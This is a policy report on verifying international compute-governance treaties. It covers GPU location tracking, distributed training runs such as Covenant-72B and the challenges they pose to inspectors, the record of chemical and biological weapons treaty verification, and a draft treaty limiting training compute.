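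Nvidia introduced its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 to help customers monitor their chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the software estimates location from server data and communication delays. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that newer cloud providers outside the United States would have to install it. The company also plans to inspect equipment after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, but has not disclosed any penalty for refusing.

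The announcement came days before Nvidia's chief executive was due to testify in Congress, where the company was under pressure over its dealings with Megaspeed. At that point the software covered just over 100,000 data centre chips, less than 2% of the Hopper and Blackwell chips Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025.

### Objections to tracking

A rule for new exports would miss the millions of AI chips already in use. Software such as Fleet Intelligence can be added to them later, but only with the owner's cooperation, and nobody who holds smuggled chips will volunteer. A registry that started now would leave out hundreds of thousands of smuggled H100-equivalents for several years, which is enough to matter under any of the limits in the table above. Supporters can argue that the problem will shrink as the old chips wear out and new ones outnumber them.

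In August 2025 Nvidia said that its chips should not have "kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them too, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). This is a serious objection to remote shutdown, but the Chip Security Act would let the government locate a diverted chip, not disable it. A chip's signed reply also need not include anything about the owner's data or models, and locating a chip to within several hundred kilometres hardly invades anyone's privacy. Customers have better reason to worry about tracking software that also collects information from their servers.

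The objection is stronger against a stricter bill that Foster plans to introduce next year. The bill would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and each chip would have to check its licence before going online. Ansari describes a possible design with up to 10,000 tiny circuits spread across the chip, each of which checks the licence and counts down an allowance of use. The circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. No working prototype exists, though. Ansari cites an estimate that controls of this kind would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them.

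Governments may also refuse to let an American company monitor computers on their territory. Industry executives warn that compulsory tracking would discourage foreign customers and help Chinese competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. For now these customers have few alternatives, because Huawei produces far less than Nvidia. A treaty could ease sovereignty concerns by having an international body run the servers and covering American and Chinese chips on the same terms. The exact addresses in a registry would still be sensitive, particularly after the bombing of declared nuclear sites in Iran.

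Tampering is harder to deal with. If an owner copied a chip's secret key, another device could reply from the approved site while the chip worked somewhere else. Ansari argues that the standard should be tamper evidence, as it is for the IAEA's seals, which inspectors can rely on as long as breaking one leaves a trace. Random visits would help here too, because inspectors could see that the chip was missing from its rack even if its replies kept arriving. These measures should be adequate against a smuggler. But a government with a good laboratory could study as many chips as it liked before trying to deceive inspectors, and nobody has tested the method against such an opponent.

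Location checks also can't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent time on a registered chip in Malaysia without moving it, so the chip would pass every check. The Commerce Department has tried to restrict such rentals with its November rule, and the Remote Access Security Act, another bill before Congress, would give the department explicit authority to regulate them.

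## Training one model across many small sites

Even if nobody can hide a large cluster, a developer could use distributed training to spread a frontier run over many small buildings, none of them large enough for a satellite to find. The technique has advanced rapidly since 2023. Developers have trained a model with more than 70 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, though with about a thousandth of the compute used in the largest known run.

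### Why training normally needs fast links

The simplest way to train a model on many chips is data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the text. It then calculates a gradient, a list showing how to change each weight to reduce the error. The groups average their gradients and make the same change to every copy. This cycle is one step, and a large run takes hundreds of thousands of steps.

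A gradient contains one number for every weight, so the groups exchange a file about as large as the model at every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) applies this to DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. At 60 megabits a second, a typical home upload speed, one exchange would take about eight days. At that rate, the run's roughly 235,000 steps would take about 5,000 years.

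Data centres avoid this problem with very fast links. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that chips in the same server exchange data at hundreds of gigabytes a second, and chips in different servers at tens of gigabytes a second. Internet connections typically carry hundreds of megabits a second, roughly a thousand times slower than the links between servers. Ordinary training also requires every copy to finish a step before any can start the next, so one slow or broken chip holds up all the others.

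### Fewer and smaller exchanges

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind found that the copies don't need to exchange updates at every step. Their method, described by Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, starts every site with the same weights. Each site trains its own copy on its own data for several hundred steps without contacting the others. It then subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with, and the sites average the differences:

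average change = (1/k) × the sum over all k sites of (starting weights − new weights)

The sites use this average to update the shared weights, then start the next round from the updated weights. The update also includes part of the change from earlier rounds, which worked better than averaging alone.

In the main experiment, eight sites exchanged updates once every 500 steps, so they communicated 500 times less than in ordinary training. The resulting model predicted text slightly better than one trained the ordinary way with the same compute in the same time. Another ordinary run spread that compute over eight times as many updates and did better still, but took eight times as long. The experiments were small, with models of at most 400 million parameters.

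Adding sites reduces the trained model's quality. In later experiments cited by Epoch AI, going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. If the pattern continues, a run on 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a centralised one to match its result.

Developers can also compress the data sent in each exchange. For Covenant-72B, the largest run described below, the developers divided most of the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position. A block therefore needed 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Each site kept the changes it had not sent and added most of them to the next round, so small changes could build up until they were large enough to send.

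Both methods require every site to hold the whole model. In pipeline parallelism, each participant holds only some of the model's layers and passes its results to whoever holds the next ones. This suits gaming cards, which have little memory, but the participants must exchange data for every batch. Avraham and colleagues made this practical over the internet by compressing the exchanges about a hundredfold.

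### Training runs over the internet

The table lists four of the best-known runs in order of compute. The FLOP figures are estimates based on six operations per parameter per token, the same assumption used earlier for Llama 3.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Training FLOP | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 2.6×10²² | 330 machines over 40 days, mostly with consumer graphics cards |
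| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 6×10²² | Up to 14 approved participants at a time, with 112 H100s |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 2.9×10²³ | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72.7 billion | 4.8×10²³ | Up to 20 at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200s |

Pluralis-8B is the best evidence so far that gaming cards can train a language model together. Machines joined the run 669 times and left it 607 times, yet the model's error stayed close to that of a centralised comparison run. The system processed 63% as much text per unit of available computing power as a group of H100s in a data centre. But at the H100 speed assumed throughout, about 20 H100s, which would fit in three servers, could have done the same training in the same 40 days.

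INTELLECT-1, from the American company Prime Intellect, scored 32.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. Epoch AI rates it about as capable as a much smaller model (1.5 billion parameters) trained in a data centre at around the same time. The smaller model used a similar amount of compute, so INTELLECT-1's weak score is probably due more to how little compute it used than to the internet connections between sites. Consilience 40B, from Nous Research, scored 24.2% on MMLU, which is no better than guessing.

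Covenant-72B was much more capable. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues report in *Covenant-72B* (2026) that the model scored 67.1% on MMLU, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre and released in 2023. Covenant-72B scored about four percentage points lower than Meta's model on two tests of common sense, and its training used a little over half as much compute.

The MMLU result somewhat overstates how well the method works. Covenant-72B scored only 62.5% before a short final training stage on selected, higher-quality text, which made up just over 1% of its training data. The two models also trained on different text, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of training over the internet. Still, the result shows that such training can produce more than toy models.

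Anyone could join the Covenant-72B run without approval, and at least 70 participants contributed at some point. An automated validator tested samples of their work by measuring whether each participant's changes reduced the model's error. In practice, though, joining required access to a server with eight of Nvidia's better chips. (A server with eight H100s, an older model, cost about $280,000 in the order cited in the Earthmade indictment.)

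Lidin and colleagues call theirs the largest run of its kind. 0G Labs (2026), a competitor, says it trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025. A larger model does not necessarily take more compute to train, because compute also depends on the amount of training text. The 0G Labs claim is harder to check, because in March 2026 the company had only just begun to retrain the model in public and was promising to release the weights.

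### Covenant-72B's traffic and total compute

Covenant-72B has 72.7 billion weights. At 4 bytes each, a full set of changes to them is about 290 gigabytes, and compressing it by a factor of 146 leaves about 2 gigabytes. Sending that at 100 megabits a second takes 160 seconds. The participants trained for 20 minutes between exchanges, so the upload would take about 12% of each round.

Lidin and colleagues report that participants spent an even higher share of their time, 94.5%, computing, because an exchange took 70 seconds on average. This is hard to reconcile with the connection speeds in the same paper, which are at most 110 megabits a second for uploads and 500 for downloads. At 110 megabits a second, the upload alone takes 145 seconds. In a full round, each participant also had to download the changes from the other 19, about 38 gigabytes, which takes ten minutes at 500 megabits a second.

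The reported time would roughly fit if the limits were in megabytes, which would make the connections eight times faster. If the stated limits are correct and each download starts only after the upload finishes, participants would have spent only about 61% of their time computing. A developer who wanted to avoid inspection might well accept that loss of computing time.

Covenant-72B's training used only 4.8×10²³ FLOP in total. Epoch AI estimates that the largest run it knew of in late 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a thousand times more. Covenant-72B's total is also a twentieth of the EU's threshold and about half the strictest training limit in the treaty proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares.

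A developer could hide a run of this size at a single site. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 H100s could finish it in two weeks, and satellites can't reliably find a site that small. Covenant-72B matters to inspectors mainly because the same methods might work for runs too large to hide in one building.

### One company with several giant sites

Companies already train single models at several data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples. People often confuse distributed and decentralised training. The paper recommends the term "distributed" for training that one organisation coordinates across distant sites, and "decentralised" for training in which a community supplies the chips and nobody is in central control.

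Inspectors also need to know how large each site is. This definition of "distributed" training covers both what OpenAI did and a run that a government secretly spread over many small buildings, but the small buildings would be much harder to find than OpenAI's sites.

Large companies split training across sites mostly because no single place can supply enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a run that would use 10 gigawatts, drawn from spare capacity near 23 gas power stations in the eastern United States. A 4,800 km ring of fibre-optic cable would connect the sites. Light takes about 24 milliseconds to go round it, and with enough fibre the sites could exchange full gradients in less than a quarter of a second. Each step would take nearly five seconds to compute, so even ordinary training, with an exchange at every step, would be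 at most about 5% slower than at a single site.

Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. But it expects companies to prefer single large campuses as long as they can get enough power, because linked sites complicate permits and engineering.

This kind of distribution would hardly make the sites harder to detect from outside. Each of the 23 sites would draw at least 300 megawatts, thirty times the size at which satellites start to find data centres reliably, and laying thousands of kilometres of cable would be hard to hide. But distribution would weaken rules based on the size of a single cluster, because an inspector who treated each site separately would underestimate the largest training run the owner could carry out.

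Europe might gain more from linking sites than the United States would. In *Pooling Europe's compute*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) estimate that Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents operating at the start of 2026, compared with roughly 1.4 million in the United States. These figures must leave out many chips, since Epoch AI counted about 20 million worldwide, so the ratio of about 11 to 1 is probably more informative than either number.

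Andersson Lipcsey and Negele conclude that linking sites would ease Europe's shortage of power at any one place and make it easier for governments to share the benefits. It could also make Europe's existing chips useful for frontier training, though it would not add any. Each European cluster in their account is too small for frontier work alone, but 123,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed would match Grok 4's training compute in about four months. The pooled sites would still be public projects with grid connections and permits, so inspectors could easily find them.

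Google has another reason to loosen the links between sites, which is to keep training running when something fails. In ordinary training, a failure anywhere can stop the whole run, and failures become more frequent as the number of chips grows. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush et al., 2026) describes a version of DiLoCo in which a central program collects updates from whichever groups of chips are ready, and the rest catch up later. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training. In real training runs, models of up to 9 billion parameters performed about as well as conventionally trained ones.

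Google DeepMind (2026) has also used this method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. The company says existing internet connections between data centres can reach these speeds. So the methods that could help someone evade a treaty will probably keep improving even if nobody develops them for that purpose.

### Many small sites

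Small sites are a harder problem because no single site needs to look unusual. Each participant in Covenant-72B exchanged about 40 gigabytes in a full round, or 2.7 terabytes a day. That is about as much data as sixteen continuous 4K video streams, which few internet providers would find unusual for a business customer.

A developer can also rent chips from several cloud companies and use them at the same time, which Ansari compares to splitting up payments to evade money-laundering rules. Training in parallel is faster than moving a run from one company to the next, and DiLoCo makes it much easier. If the cloud companies shared their records, they could look for regular exchanges with the same outside addresses. But INTELLECT-1's participants exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and Kryś and colleagues point out that a developer could vary the timing to hide the pattern.

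These methods also undermine Scher and Thiergart's proposal to limit groups of chips at known sites to slow outside connections. Each participant in Covenant-72B's training used a group of at least eight chips and an ordinary connection. The limit would have to be far stricter to stop this kind of training, and might then interfere with normal use. Ansari cites other researchers who consider restrictions on networking "increasingly questionable" for the same reason.

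A government that wanted to stop a fully decentralised training run might have nobody it could order to shut it down. As of 2025, Kryś and colleagues knew of no fully decentralised system. Pluralis-8B was not one either, since its developers ran a single program that admitted every machine. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their updates through storage provided by Cloudflare, an American company that a court could presumably order to cut them off. Developers of these systems want to remove such weak points, so later systems may not have them.

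A training run that needs 10,000 H100s for a month in one building would need at least as many if it were spread across a hundred buildings, and probably more, because model quality falls as sites are added. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls and other limits on chips to remain relevant. The same should be true of a chip registry.

### Whether the gap matters yet

The compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz think fears about distributed training are overstated. In *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, they say that only about a dozen companies own enough compute for a frontier model, even counting all their sites together. Governments could track these companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies can see who rents a lot of compute. They add that secret sites would need large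 fibre-optic connections, which would be easy to spot.

The argument about ownership is strong for frontier models. The argument about cables is weaker, because Covenant-72B was trained without new ones. Training a much larger model would mean sending more data between sites, but Epoch AI thinks bandwidth is unlikely to be the limit soon, because developers have enough untried ways to reduce that traffic. It expects the main obstacle to be finding enough chips.

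That obstacle is large. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the network that trained Covenant-72B could perform 9×10¹⁷ useful operations a second, about 300 times fewer than a leading data centre. This estimate looks too high. The published settings show 20 participants processing about 236 million tokens in 20 minutes, which comes to 9×10¹⁶ operations a second, so the gap was probably closer to 3,000 times.

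Epoch AI found that the compute used in training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had recently grown fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. But the early growth started from tiny experiments. Covenant-72B used no more compute than the top of the range that Epoch AI gave for earlier runs, and Pluralis-8B, which came later, used far less. These runs show little sign that the 20-fold rate is continuing.

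Epoch AI looked at two older projects to estimate how much computing power volunteers could supply. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, was fast enough at its peak to perform 2×10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, about the size of GPT-4's training run. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips and buildings could support a run of about 3×10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that training runs over the internet could keep growing quickly for three to six years but probably won't reach the frontier this decade.

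Both examples are open projects that pay or persuade strangers to take part. A government would not need to recruit anyone and could install its own chips at sites with better network connections. It would be limited by the number of chips it could obtain without inspectors noticing, so the slow growth of volunteer networks is only partly reassuring for a treaty.

The lag is also less reassuring if the aim is to keep a particular ability out of reach, because the participants could fall further behind the frontier every year and still reach that ability eventually. At the slowest of the rates given earlier, an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today will take about 4×10²³ in three years. Training Covenant-72B already took slightly more than that. But small developers may benefit less from better methods than large ones, and training over the internet lowers quality somewhat, so reaching the ability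 would probably take them longer than three years.

Reinforcement learning could shorten the wait, because separate sites can generate practice attempts, even with a slightly outdated copy of the model, and send them back later. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way to train INTELLECT-2 from an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the weights. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests suggesting that INTELLECT-2 was worse than the model it started from, but they add that this may have had nothing to do with the use of distant machines.

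*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), from MIRI, is the most direct study of evasion. In its simulations, a determined developer could exceed current compute thresholds using only sites too small to register. Rahman considers the extra cost too high to be attractive at present, but thinks developers may be willing to pay it if regulation restricts them. Ansari writes that inspectors' ability to physically detect frontier runs could weaken within a decade if distributed training continues to scale.

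## Chemical and biological weapons treaties, where no ingredient is scarce

If developers can train dangerous models on chips that nobody tracks, AI inspectors will be in the same position as chemical weapons inspectors, who have never had a scarce input to count. In the first large gas attack of the First World War, at Ypres in 1915, German troops released about 150 tonnes of chlorine. Companies now make tens of millions of tonnes of chlorine a year for water treatment, plastics and medicines. Biological weapons are even harder to control through their ingredients, because a few bacteria can multiply into a large supply.

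Most governments have nevertheless agreed to ban both kinds of weapon, though only the chemical treaty has inspectors. Outside nuclear arms control, Baker counts just two major agreements since the Second World War that required verification. They are the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty limiting tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe, which its members have since abandoned.

### Declared weapons and declared factories

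The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states, which may not develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the treaty's inspections. The OPCW's founders modelled it on the IAEA, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024).

The OPCW can be most confident about weapons that states have declared. Eight states, one of which asked not to be named, declared a total of 72,304 tonnes, according to the OPCW's report on 2024 (OPCW, 2025). Inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all the declared stockpiles by July 2023.

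OPCW inspectors could confirm that a country had destroyed the chemical weapons it declared, but they could not be as sure that it had declared them all. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed the nearly 40,000 tonnes it had declared. Six months later, someone poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

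The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon mainly by its purpose. A toxic chemical is legal if its owner intends it for industry, medicine, research or protection against chemical weapons, and if its type and amount fit that purpose. This definition covers poisons that nobody has invented yet. But inspectors can't measure intent, so they compare a plant's equipment, records and stocks with the peaceful work its owner has declared.

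Three lists of chemicals, called schedules, help inspectors decide where to look. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with almost no use except as weapons, Schedule 2 those with some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 those that industry uses in bulk. A fourth category covers factories that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, because their equipment might also be able to make weapons. The table gives the main thresholds and the OPCW's figures for 2024.

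| Category | Example | Yearly production that a state must declare | Sites open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Average gap between visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | 100 grams for medicine or research | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | 1 tonne for most precursors | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
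| Other organic chemicals | Many solvents | 200 tonnes, or 30 for some types | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years |

States had declared 5,502 sites in all, of which 5,072 were large enough to inspect. A factory in the last category has about a 3% chance of being inspected each year, or 27% over ten years. The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year before the pandemic and 200 in 2024.

Schedules also go out of date. Novichok agents were not on any schedule at the time of the Salisbury poisoning, although using them as weapons was already illegal. Members added them in 2019.

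The paperwork is unreliable even where nobody is suspected of cheating. In 108 of the 200 inspections in 2024, the inspectors recommended that the state add information to its declarations, and three of the plants should not have been on the inspection list. Exporting and importing states separately report shipments of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, and their reports disagreed on 567 (70%) of the 807 shipments between members in 2023 that were above the declaration threshold. Many of these discrepancies could come from differences in how countries classify and date shipments, but they make a real diversion harder to notice. A chip registry would also need to match records across borders, although serial numbers should make that easier.

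### Trade secrets and challenge inspections

Chemical companies had to be persuaded that inspectors would not pass their recipes to competitors. At most plants, the OPCW gives five days' notice and stays for no more than a day. Plant staff can cover equipment that has nothing to do with the inspection and withhold unrelated records. If inspectors analyse a sample, they can set their software to report only matches with a library of relevant chemicals, so the rest of the recipe stays hidden. They used sampling at only six plants in 2024.

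National laws oblige companies to take part. UK officials collect information from about 350 organisations a year, according to the government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. British law requires these organisations to admit OPCW inspectors, and anyone who wants to make or hold the most toxic chemicals needs a licence.

The convention provides a much stronger tool for suspected cheating, the challenge inspection. Any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The accused state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. It can then negotiate over what the inspectors may see, but it must give them some access inside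 the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect. The OPCW recorded no request in 2024, and its Executive Council's agenda for July 2025 still included a report on the staff's readiness to conduct such an inspection.

Governments have several reasons not to request a challenge inspection. The accuser may have to reveal what its spies know, and it will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. The accused may demand an inspection in return. Four and a half days is also long enough to move a small stock, though chemical traces are harder to remove. The United States has publicly accused Russia of keeping an undeclared chemical weapons programme but has not requested a challenge inspection there.

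States have preferred to invite inspectors to their own territory. Britain did so after the Salisbury poisoning, and Ukraine did in 2024, when two laboratories found tear gas in a grenade and in soil from a trench. Such visits can identify the chemical used in an attack, but they don't get inspectors into the country suspected of making it.

### What Syria declared and what it hid

Syria joined the convention in September 2013 under threat of American air strikes. The previous month, rockets filled with sarin had hit Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus, killing more than 1,400 civilians, according to Asharq Al-Awsat.

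President Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships had taken all of them out of the country by June 2014, in the middle of a civil war, and other states then destroyed them. Inspectors also confirmed the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

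OPCW staff soon found that Syria's declaration was incomplete. Under questioning, the government amended it 20 times, adding a production facility, four research sites, work on six more chemical agents and a substantial amount of munitions. In 2018 inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at a research centre in Barzah, a district of Damascus, and six years later Syria had still not explained it satisfactorily. By the end of 2024 the OPCW had raised 26 issues and resolved seven.

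The inspectors therefore knew that Syria's account was wrong and told the member states so year after year, but they could not find the missing weapons. In 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to correct its declaration. Syria did not, and in 2021 the member states suspended its voting rights.

Assad fled in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. The OPCW now had information on more than 100 possible sites beyond the 26 Syria had declared. In May 2026 its team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some were of the types used at Ghouta and in two attacks in 2017, according to Military Times' *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026). In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, and in early November they found what was probably more equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

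The search is far from over. By late May inspectors had visited just over 20 places, and 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo that Syria had reported to them. UN News' *Syria* reports that France thinks the discoveries have only begun to reveal the extent of the hidden programme, while Russia questions how quickly the OPCW seems to be assigning blame. As in Iraq in 1991, inspectors reached the hidden part of the programme only after the government that hid it had lost a war.

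### How investigators established the use of chlorine

Syria did not have to declare its ordinary industrial chlorine. Even the Executive Council's 2020 order covered only chlorine that Syria did not intend for permitted purposes. A complete inventory would have helped little, because a few cylinders hold a tiny amount compared with what a country uses to treat its water.

Investigators instead gathered evidence after the attacks. In 2014 the OPCW set up a fact-finding mission, which interviewed survivors and doctors from three villages in northern Syria. It concluded with high confidence that someone had used chlorine as a weapon there.

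Chlorine gas disperses quickly, and the chloride it leaves behind is also in table salt. But the gas reacts with resin in wood to form compounds such as bornyl chloride. Laboratories can detect these compounds, which rarely have another explanation. Investigators compared these results with victims' symptoms, damage to the cylinders and holes in the roofs above them.

To identify the attacker, investigators had to establish who had dropped the cylinders. In several cases witnesses had heard or seen helicopters, which only the government's side was flying. The best-known case is Douma, near Damascus. In 2023 an OPCW team concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders there in April 2018, killing 43 people. The team drew on 70 samples, 66 witness statements, and computer models of how the cylinders fell and the gas spread. Syria and Russia rejected the finding,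 and two former OPCW inspectors had publicly disputed an earlier report on the attack.

Sarin is easier to trace to its maker than industrial chlorine, which carries no comparable signature. After an attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, chemists matched impurities in the sarin to a precursor from the stock that Syria had handed over in 2014.

Investigators can be very confident about an attack only if they have good evidence from the scene, and reaching a conclusion often takes several years. In February 2024 they reported that the Islamic State group had used mustard gas at Marea more than eight years earlier. In two other reports that year, they found too little evidence to say whether anyone had used chemical weapons in three alleged attacks in 2017.

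### A biological treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectorate. A member that suspects cheating can consult the others or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

Governments accepted this weakness for political as well as technical reasons. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because it doubted their military value, and the Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory. Counting germs would not have worked anyway, because a state doesn't need to keep a stock. A bacterium that divides every half hour can become a trillion in 20 hours, given enough food. A state can grow bacteria in the tanks that drug companies use for vaccines, and many of the relevant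 species also occur in nature.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer and employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible.

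The programme stayed largely hidden until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. British and American experts toured four of the sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that looked suited to weapons work, but their hosts insisted that it was for defence, and the visit did not settle the matter. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. Scientists who visited Sverdlovsk that year mapped where the victims had been and found that, on a single day, most were in a narrow strip downwind of the military plant.

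From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and accept visits and investigations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the measures would expose trade secrets and its own biodefence work without catching cheats. Supporters thought that even imperfect visits would make cheating riskier. The talks collapsed because they needed consensus, and that December the United States tried to end the negotiators' mandate.

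In 2022 members set up a new working group that can discuss verification. It aimed to finish by the end of 2025, but its mandate allows it to continue until the next review conference, due by 2027. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with an AI verification system, but gave no details. As of 2026 the convention still has no verification system. In CBW Magazine (2025), Malcolm Dando and Simon Whitby, long-standing advocates of a stronger treaty, wrote that early progress was unlikely. They want declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemicals.

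For now, members exchange yearly reports on laboratories and defence programmes. Many don't submit one, and nobody has the authority to check the reports of those that do. The treaty can therefore give almost no assurance that a determined government is complying.

### What AI researchers borrow

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* borrows more from the chemical treaty than most AI proposals do. It recommends compulsory declarations of data centres and challenge inspections of sites suspected of exceeding a compute limit. It also cites the tracking of precursor chemicals as a precedent for controlling compute rather than models.

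The paper claims that the OPCW's combination of methods makes it difficult for a state to run a chemical weapons programme undetected. Syria's record only partly supports this, since inspectors detected the gaps in its declaration but could not find the weapons for more than ten years. The paper concedes that enforcement is difficult against powerful or uncooperative states, especially during a war. It does not discuss the fact that nobody has used the challenge inspections it proposes copying.

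Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, identify a more basic difference, which is that existing arms control relies on physical measurements that independent experts can check against an agreed standard. Two laboratories can analyse the same soil and agree that it contains sarin. No comparable test can show in advance that an AI model will cause harm, and methods for examining a model's inner workings are not yet reliable enough to convince experts on both sides of a dispute.

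Investigators would also find it harder to trace the use of AI than the use of chemical weapons. A gas attack leaves residues, victims and often a cylinder, whereas a cyberattack planned with an AI model might leave no evidence of which model the attacker used or who trained it.

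## What governments could do if compute cannot be tracked well enough

Governments that cannot account for every large cluster could track much smaller groups of chips, rely more on informants and purchase records, restrict AI research, or threaten to sabotage a rival's most dangerous projects. They could also accept that capable AI will spread, and focus on regulating its developers and defending against misuse. All of these options require some knowledge of who has compute, though a few need far less than a complete list of chips.

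### Tracking clusters of more than sixteen chips

The most demanding proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty by Scher and three colleagues at MIRI. It aims to prevent superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the treaty through a council on which each had a veto. A technical body would organise inspections. It could also change the compute limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

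Article IV limits training. The costs below use the chip speed and the rental price of $2.50 an hour assumed earlier.

| Size of training run | Approximate cost | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | Under $17,000 | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | $17,000 to $1.7 million | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Over $1.7 million | Banned |

The ban would start at about a third of the compute used for DeepSeek V3. Scher and his co-authors set it low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs and better methods will produce more capable models with the same compute. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 existing models were above the limit. People could keep using these models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

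To get a training run approved, a developer would have to give inspectors access to all the code and data and use only training methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to agree in writing. Two governments would therefore have to approve a run costing as little as $17,000, which many university departments could afford. The technical body could exempt activities it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

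Article V requires owners to keep every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents at a declared site that inspectors can visit. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of small clusters might have to move them to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments would register the chips, update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so that nobody could remove working chips from the register by reporting them as broken.

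The draft's timetable is inconsistent. Article V gives governments 120 days to find and gather all these clusters, but an appendix allows two years for those with 16 to 100 H100-equivalents. The longer period looks more realistic because, according to the draft, clusters below about 100 H100-equivalents will be difficult to find.

Under Article VI, inspectors would follow new chips from the factories that make the logic and memory dies to the data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and members would normally refuse to sell chips to countries outside the treaty. Article VII adds continuous checks on how the chips are used. If inspectors could not verify a chip's use, its owner would have to switch it off. However, foreign inspectors might get less access to military and intelligence data centres, where a government would be most likely to put a secret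 project.

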